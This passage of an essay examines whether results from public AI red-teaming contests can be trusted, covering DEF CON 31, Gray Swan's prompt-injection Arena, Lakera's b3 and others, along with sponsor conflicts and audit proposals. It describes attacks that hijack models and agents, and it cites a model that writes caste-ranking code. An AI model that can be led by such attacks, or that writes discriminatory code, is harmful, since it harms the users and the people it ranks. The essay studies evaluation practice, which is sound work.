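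Academic conferences have also accepted this work, and AI developers use it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* passed peer review at NeurIPS and b3 appeared at ICLR, both main machine-learning conferences. Anthropic reports its models' results on Gray Swan benchmarks in its system cards. Dziemian and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4.5 as an example of a developer using Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. OpenAI rebuilt the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena to test GPT-Red.

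Each of these signs is weaker than it looks. CAISI was praising a project it had worked on, and the benefits it describes are mostly the data and what evaluators can learn from them. An institute can want the attacks without accepting the host's conclusions. Peer reviewers rarely recalculate results from the raw data, and the NeurIPS reviewers accepted a paper that reports an overall success rate of 12.7%, which is hard to reconcile with its own chart of individual models. Anthropic has an obvious reason to cite a benchmark on which its models outperform its rivals' models.

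Neither the contest papers nor the press coverage measures whether running an open contest makes anyone more willing to believe the organiser. Gray Swan may owe some of its standing to other things, such as its researchers' posts at Carnegie Mellon University. A fairly simple experiment could test the effect of a contest directly. Researchers could show officials the same finding, tell half of them that it came from an open contest and the other half that it came from the same company's private testing, and ask each group how far they believed it.

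### DEF CON 31, where the praise came before the results

The best-known public contest almost didn't happen. AI Village, which runs AI events at the DEF CON conference, wanted to let hackers attack commercial models in August 2023. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers recalls that a few AI companies were interested until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. People then began posting its failures online, and the companies' lawyers and press officers saw hackers who offered to find more as part of the same problem. By the end of January the organisers had decided to cancel.

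Austin Carson, who founded SeedAI to campaign for wider access to AI, revived the plan. In March 2023 he hosted a trial at the SXSW festival in Texas, using an open model and about 30 community-college students. Staff of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) liked the trial, and the companies came back with the office's support. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the eight that supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI built the testing platform.

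The organisers needed the companies' cooperation because the companies may ban ordinary users who keep asking for forbidden material. In return, the organisers agreed to hide which model was which and to wait six months before disclosing flaws, much as security researchers give a software company time to fix a bug.

According to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. SeedAI had flown in 220 of the participants, who were students from 18 states. On the first morning of the event, a fault used up people's registration codes before their accounts existed. The quick repair put passwords into web addresses and so into the security logs, which the organisers then had to clean.

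Mislove (2023) published an official assessment, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, within weeks of the event. He wrote that the event had demonstrated how well external red teaming can identify new risks and had helped to create norms for continuous testing, but also that the organisers were still analysing the results. Mislove worked at OSTP, which had helped to design the challenge. His praise therefore rested on the event having taken place and drawn a crowd, since nobody yet knew what the participants had found.

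The public had even less information. During the event, Dark Reading's *DEF CON's AI Village Pits Hackers Against LLMs to Find Flaws* reported that participants had found dozens of vulnerabilities but that the details were secret. It included one tester's example, in which a model refused to write code that discriminated by race but readily wrote code to rank people by caste. *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reports that OSTP and the Congressional AI Caucus received information from the contest.

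The full report came out on 3 April 2024, nearly eight months after the event and about seven weeks after the agreed six-month wait ended. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) notes that the report was written by people from Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that led the challenge design, and from Cohere and Google. Those two companies had supplied some of the models under attack. The partners also saw the report before the public.

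Press accounts of the event's findings differ considerably. CyberScoop wrote soon afterwards that it had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. After the report appeared, ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* said that chatbots were rather hard to trick. Both accounts may be fair, because the tasks varied in difficulty. The AI Village organiser recalls that participants could complete some of them, such as getting a model to do bad arithmetic, with a single message on any of the models. The researchers did not oversell their work. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports them as saying that public red teaming could not replace other safeguards, and the event had covered only text.

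The event's effects are hard to identify. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two months later, mentions red teaming eight times, but the largest companies had promised the White House external testing before the event. The clearest effect was on the next contest, the 2024 bounty on OLMo, which CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes as less flashy and more procedural than its predecessor. The companies also received the 2023 data, but Mislove wrote before they could have done much with it.

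### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and their colleagues argue that when companies and officials present red teaming as the answer to every risk, they come close to security theatre, which is protection that reassures people without making them much safer. The six cases in their study are DEF CON 31 and company tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude.

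Feffer and Sinha's evidence is mostly about how the red-team exercises were staffed, reported and acted on. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases, and the complete cost in none. Crowdsourced testers had little time, so they tended to go for harms that were easy to produce and may have left harder ones untested. Every exercise found problems, but none led the organisation to withhold the model. Feffer and Sinha suspect that a company's own team may never recommend withholding a model, while outsiders who might recommend it lack the power to enforce it.

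Feffer and Sinha object to people using the vague term "red teaming" to quiet concerns about safety. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and they found that in every case it revealed failures that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

The Arena contests are much less vague than the exercises in that review, because each scenario defines harm and success. They are weaker on consequences, since Dziemian and colleagues say who received the attacks but not what any developer changed as a result. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* similarly asks for more detail on how OpenAI acts on the findings of a challenge it ran.

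A contest can therefore produce accurate figures and still be just for show, if a developer advertises its participation and then does nothing about the findings. That would be a reason to distrust the developer, but whether to believe the figures depends on how the evaluator ran the contest.

### The case for believing an open contest

The argument for believing evaluators who run contests is that participants choose whether to enter, so the evaluator can't pick testers who will go easy on a model, and that prizes give participants a reason to try hard. On this argument, hidden model names also stop participants from favouring a company, and outside judges stop the organiser from doing so. Anyone who still has doubts can check the published data.

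Open entry gives some reason to believe a contest's results. Gray Swan didn't choose the 464 people who entered the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and all of them gained by breaking models. But Gray Swan and its partners chose nearly everything else that could affect the result: the scenarios, the models, the pass mark and the ban on automated tools. An evaluator that wanted a certain model to do well could choose scenarios that suited that model, without needing friendly testers. Some of the best participants probably also hope to work for Gray Swan, which gives them a reason not to criticise its contests in public.

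Once participants have broken a model, how hard they tried hardly matters. If they mostly fail, as with Claude Opus 4.5, the result is credible only to the extent that they tried hard. The best evidence of effort in that case is the roughly 12,000 attempts on the model, since the size of a prize pool is a poor measure of how people responded to it.

Hiding the models' names protects against bias in the participants but not in the organiser, who knows which model is which. A participant who noticed that three aliases were missing from the computer-use scenarios could also have guessed that they belonged to the models without image support. That would have narrowed down which models the aliases stood for, but it would not have identified any of the best-known commercial models.

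The DEF CON companies wanted anonymity to protect themselves. Gray Swan hid the names during the contest and published them with the results. If an organiser keeps the names hidden afterwards, readers cannot tell which company has a problem.

The outside judges were not fully independent. In 2025, staff of the UK institute ruled on appeals. They were independent of the companies and had no model in the contest, but their institute was a sponsor and some of its staff wrote the paper. In the later contest, the two institutes commented on the scoring, and a program and a language model determined the verdicts. When Gray Swan's researchers replayed the 2025 attacks on 19 models, they used OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, although it was also one of the models being tested. It may have judged its own replies fairly, but readers would have more reason to believe that if a model from outside the comparison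 had checked a sample.

These arrangements are still better than letting a developer judge reports about its own model. McGregor and colleagues disclose that at DEF CON in 2024, staff of OLMo's own safety programme sat on the panel that ruled on reports about OLMo and awarded the money. The panel paid out most of its budget, but participants whose reports it rejected had to accept the judgment of the model's own developers.

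Published data is the weakest part of the case, because so few of the later contest's attacks are public that nobody outside the partnership can check its count of successful attacks. Anyone who doubts that Opus 4.5 is more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro can still write new attacks and use the published software to run them on both models in the contest's scenarios, without trusting Gray Swan's attacks or counts. This can test how the two models rank, but not the success rates reported for them.

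When contests keep their attacks private, readers can't test why their results disagree. The organisers of the 2025 challenge found that reasoning before an answer made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust and hardly affected o3-mini. Bazinska and colleagues tested more models and found that most became more secure with reasoning on, which they say contradicts the earlier conclusion. The newer models may use reasoning better, or the two sets of attacks may exploit different weaknesses. Running both sets on the same models, with reasoning on and off, could help explain the difference, but outsiders can't do this because Gray Swan and Lakera have both withheld their strongest attacks.

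The argument also holds only if the organiser would have published the results whatever they were, an assumption its supporters rarely mention. An evaluator could run several fair contests and write up only the ones that suited it. There is no evidence that Gray Swan does this. But the newer benchmark that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5 seems to come from a contest that Gray Swan had not written up on its news page by August 2026, so readers who see the scores in the system card can't look up the contest's results.

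### Who pays, who proposes and who sells

The companies whose models participants attack help pay for the contests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the 2025 challenge along with the UK institute, and other developers have joined since. Anthropic proposed the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and made suggestions about its design and the paper. Of the paper's 31 authors, nine are from Gray Swan and five from the two government institutes. The other 17 work for companies with a model in the contest: 11 at Meta, three at Anthropic and three at OpenAI.

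The results only partly match what favouritism towards the companies involved would produce. The company that proposed the contest had the most robust model, and the least robust came from Google, which has no author on the paper. But Meta has more authors than any other organisation and advised on the scenarios, yet its SecAlign model was among the easier targets. Amazon also helped with the scenarios, and its Nova 1 Premier did badly. xAI has no author on the paper, but its Grok 4 and OpenAI's models came closest to the Claude models in the replayed attacks.

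Stronger evidence comes from a competitor, Lakera, whose data ranks Anthropic similarly. Lakera used different players, scenarios and scoring, and nobody from Anthropic co-wrote its paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 34 models on its b3 benchmark. If Anthropic's models had done well in the Arena only because the company knew what kind of scenarios to expect, they would probably have done worse on Lakera's. The two comparisons aren't completely separate, since staff of the UK institute worked on both, but the institute has no model to promote.

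Excluding the companies altogether would create other problems, because an organiser depends on them for access and, in the later Arena contest, for switching off their filters. It is more practical to limit what sponsors may decide. A company can supply access and money without helping to choose the scenarios or commenting on the paper before publication. This contest did not observe such a limit, but the paper at least states who did what, so readers can see this.

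Gray Swan's own interests are harder to deal with. Kahn reports that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. It also sells security products that draw on its contest data, and alarming results are good for sales. These interests do not necessarily cancel out. Clients want good results and the sales staff want bad ones, but both would be satisfied if every model could be broken and the models of important clients broke least often. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena produced roughly that result.

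This doesn't mean that anyone arranged the results. OpenAI's GPT-Red also succeeded in the same arena, and Lakera's data supports the high rank of the Claude models. The conflict of interest matters more for things that nobody else can check, such as the exact number of successes or the choice to emphasise that every model failed over the large differences between models.

Lakera sells defences for AI applications, but the b3 benchmark ranks other companies' models without adding external defences, so Lakera did not grade its own products. It still gains if readers conclude that models need extra protection.

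Government partners also have interests. CAISI has published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek easier to hijack than leading American ones, and a critic might suspect it of wanting the contest to produce the same result. Participants did break DeepSeek's model in every scenario it faced, but the model with the highest attack success rate was American, so national loyalty can't explain the ranking.

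Of the partners that receive the full data from the later contest, only the two institutes have no model of their own in it, so they could verify the results for everyone else. CAISI says it will use the data to comment on the design of future contests and to improve its own measurements, but doesn't mention checking the count of successful attacks. Until one of the institutes publishes such a check, their access to the data is a reason to think a serious error would come to light, but it doesn't prove that anyone has looked for one.

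### Whether a bigger contest is a better one

Organisers like to report how many people took part. In a March 2026 press release, Stormrae (2026), a company that runs AI games on the Solana blockchain, announced a record and said that 14,959 people had sent 64,526 prompts trying to break its agent, King Arthur. According to the release, five succeeded and shared more than $28,000 from a pool that the agent controlled.

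| Event | People | Messages or attempts | Average per person | Systems under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormrae's King Arthur, 2026 | 14,959 | 64,526 | 4 | 1 |
| DEF CON 31, 2023 | 2,244 | 164,208 | 73 | Models from 8 companies |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 13 models |

The DEF CON figure probably includes the models' replies, but even half of it would exceed Stormrae's total. Stormrae had 32 times as many participants as the Arena and about a quarter as many attempts. Stormrae bases its claim to a record on a comparison of King Arthur with DEF CON 31, which it says had about 2,500 participants. The comparison leaves out Gandalf, which has had about a million players.

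Five of the 64,526 prompts sent to King Arthur succeeded, or about one in 12,900, while participants in the Arena broke Claude Opus 4.5 once in 200 attempts. This roughly 65-fold difference doesn't show that King Arthur was more robust, because Stormrae's press release doesn't say which model it used or what instructions or filters protected it. Stormrae also doesn't say how many of the prompts were serious attacks, and someone who sends four messages has hardly begun to test a defence.

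Repeated attempts were expensive because participants had to buy credits to play. Seventy percent of that money went into the prize pool. If the pool had no other source and the winners received all of it, participants spent about $40,000 in total, or 62 cents per prompt. Gray Swan's participants paid nothing and could revise an attack hundreds of times. Stormrae presumably kept the other 30%, so it would have earned more from each additional player, even if that player's attempts revealed little about the agent.

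The game's agent paid winners on a public blockchain, so outsiders can in principle confirm the five payments, which most contests don't allow. The blockchain doesn't show whether 14,959 different people took part, because one person can open many accounts, and Stormrae doesn't explain how it counted participants.

A small contest can be more informative than a larger one if its participants suit the question. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a government-run event in which just over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leak data. In an earlier edition of the event, people from nine countries looked for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages. A much larger crowd of English speakers could have missed most of these stereotypes. Judges also need to suit the question. When AI Village rehearsed its DEF CON contest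 at Howard University, the organiser couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background to understand them.

### What would make a contest's report checkable

Organisers could make their results much easier to believe without publishing a single dangerous attack. Some of the items below follow the list of questions that Feffer and Sinha drew up for red-teaming exercises, which asks, for example, who may see the findings and who is responsible for fixing the problems. A checkable report would include:

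1. The rules, the scoring criteria and the list of scenarios that will count, all fixed before the contest opens. Dziemian and colleagues excluded their pilot wave from the results. That is probably sensible, but a reader should be able to see that they decided it in advance.
2. The exact version and settings of every model, including which filters were on. The paper on the later Arena contest does this fairly well.
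3. Each sponsor's payment and role, any other business between the organiser and the tested companies, and whether anyone could delay or block publication. The same paper describes the partners' roles but not their payments.
4. One row of data for every attempt, without the attack itself: an anonymous number for the participant, the model, the scenario, the time and the verdict. With this, outsiders could recalculate every success rate and see how much the ranking depends on the 50 busiest people.
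5. A cryptographic fingerprint of every attack, published when the contest closes. If an auditor later sees the attacks, the fingerprints will reveal whether the organiser has altered or added any. The MD5 hashes that Gray Swan used to remove duplicates would be too weak, because people can construct two different texts with the same MD5 hash.
6. The judge's error rates on random samples of accepted and rejected attacks, which people with no stake in the result have checked by hand.
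7. What each developer changed because of the contest, and when.
8. A replay of a random sample of the successful attacks by an outside body, which publishes its results even if they disagree with the organiser's.

The auditor has to replay the attacks while the models are still available, and should run each one several times. The UK institute and CAISI already have the attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and could replay them now, preferably with staff who didn't work on the paper.
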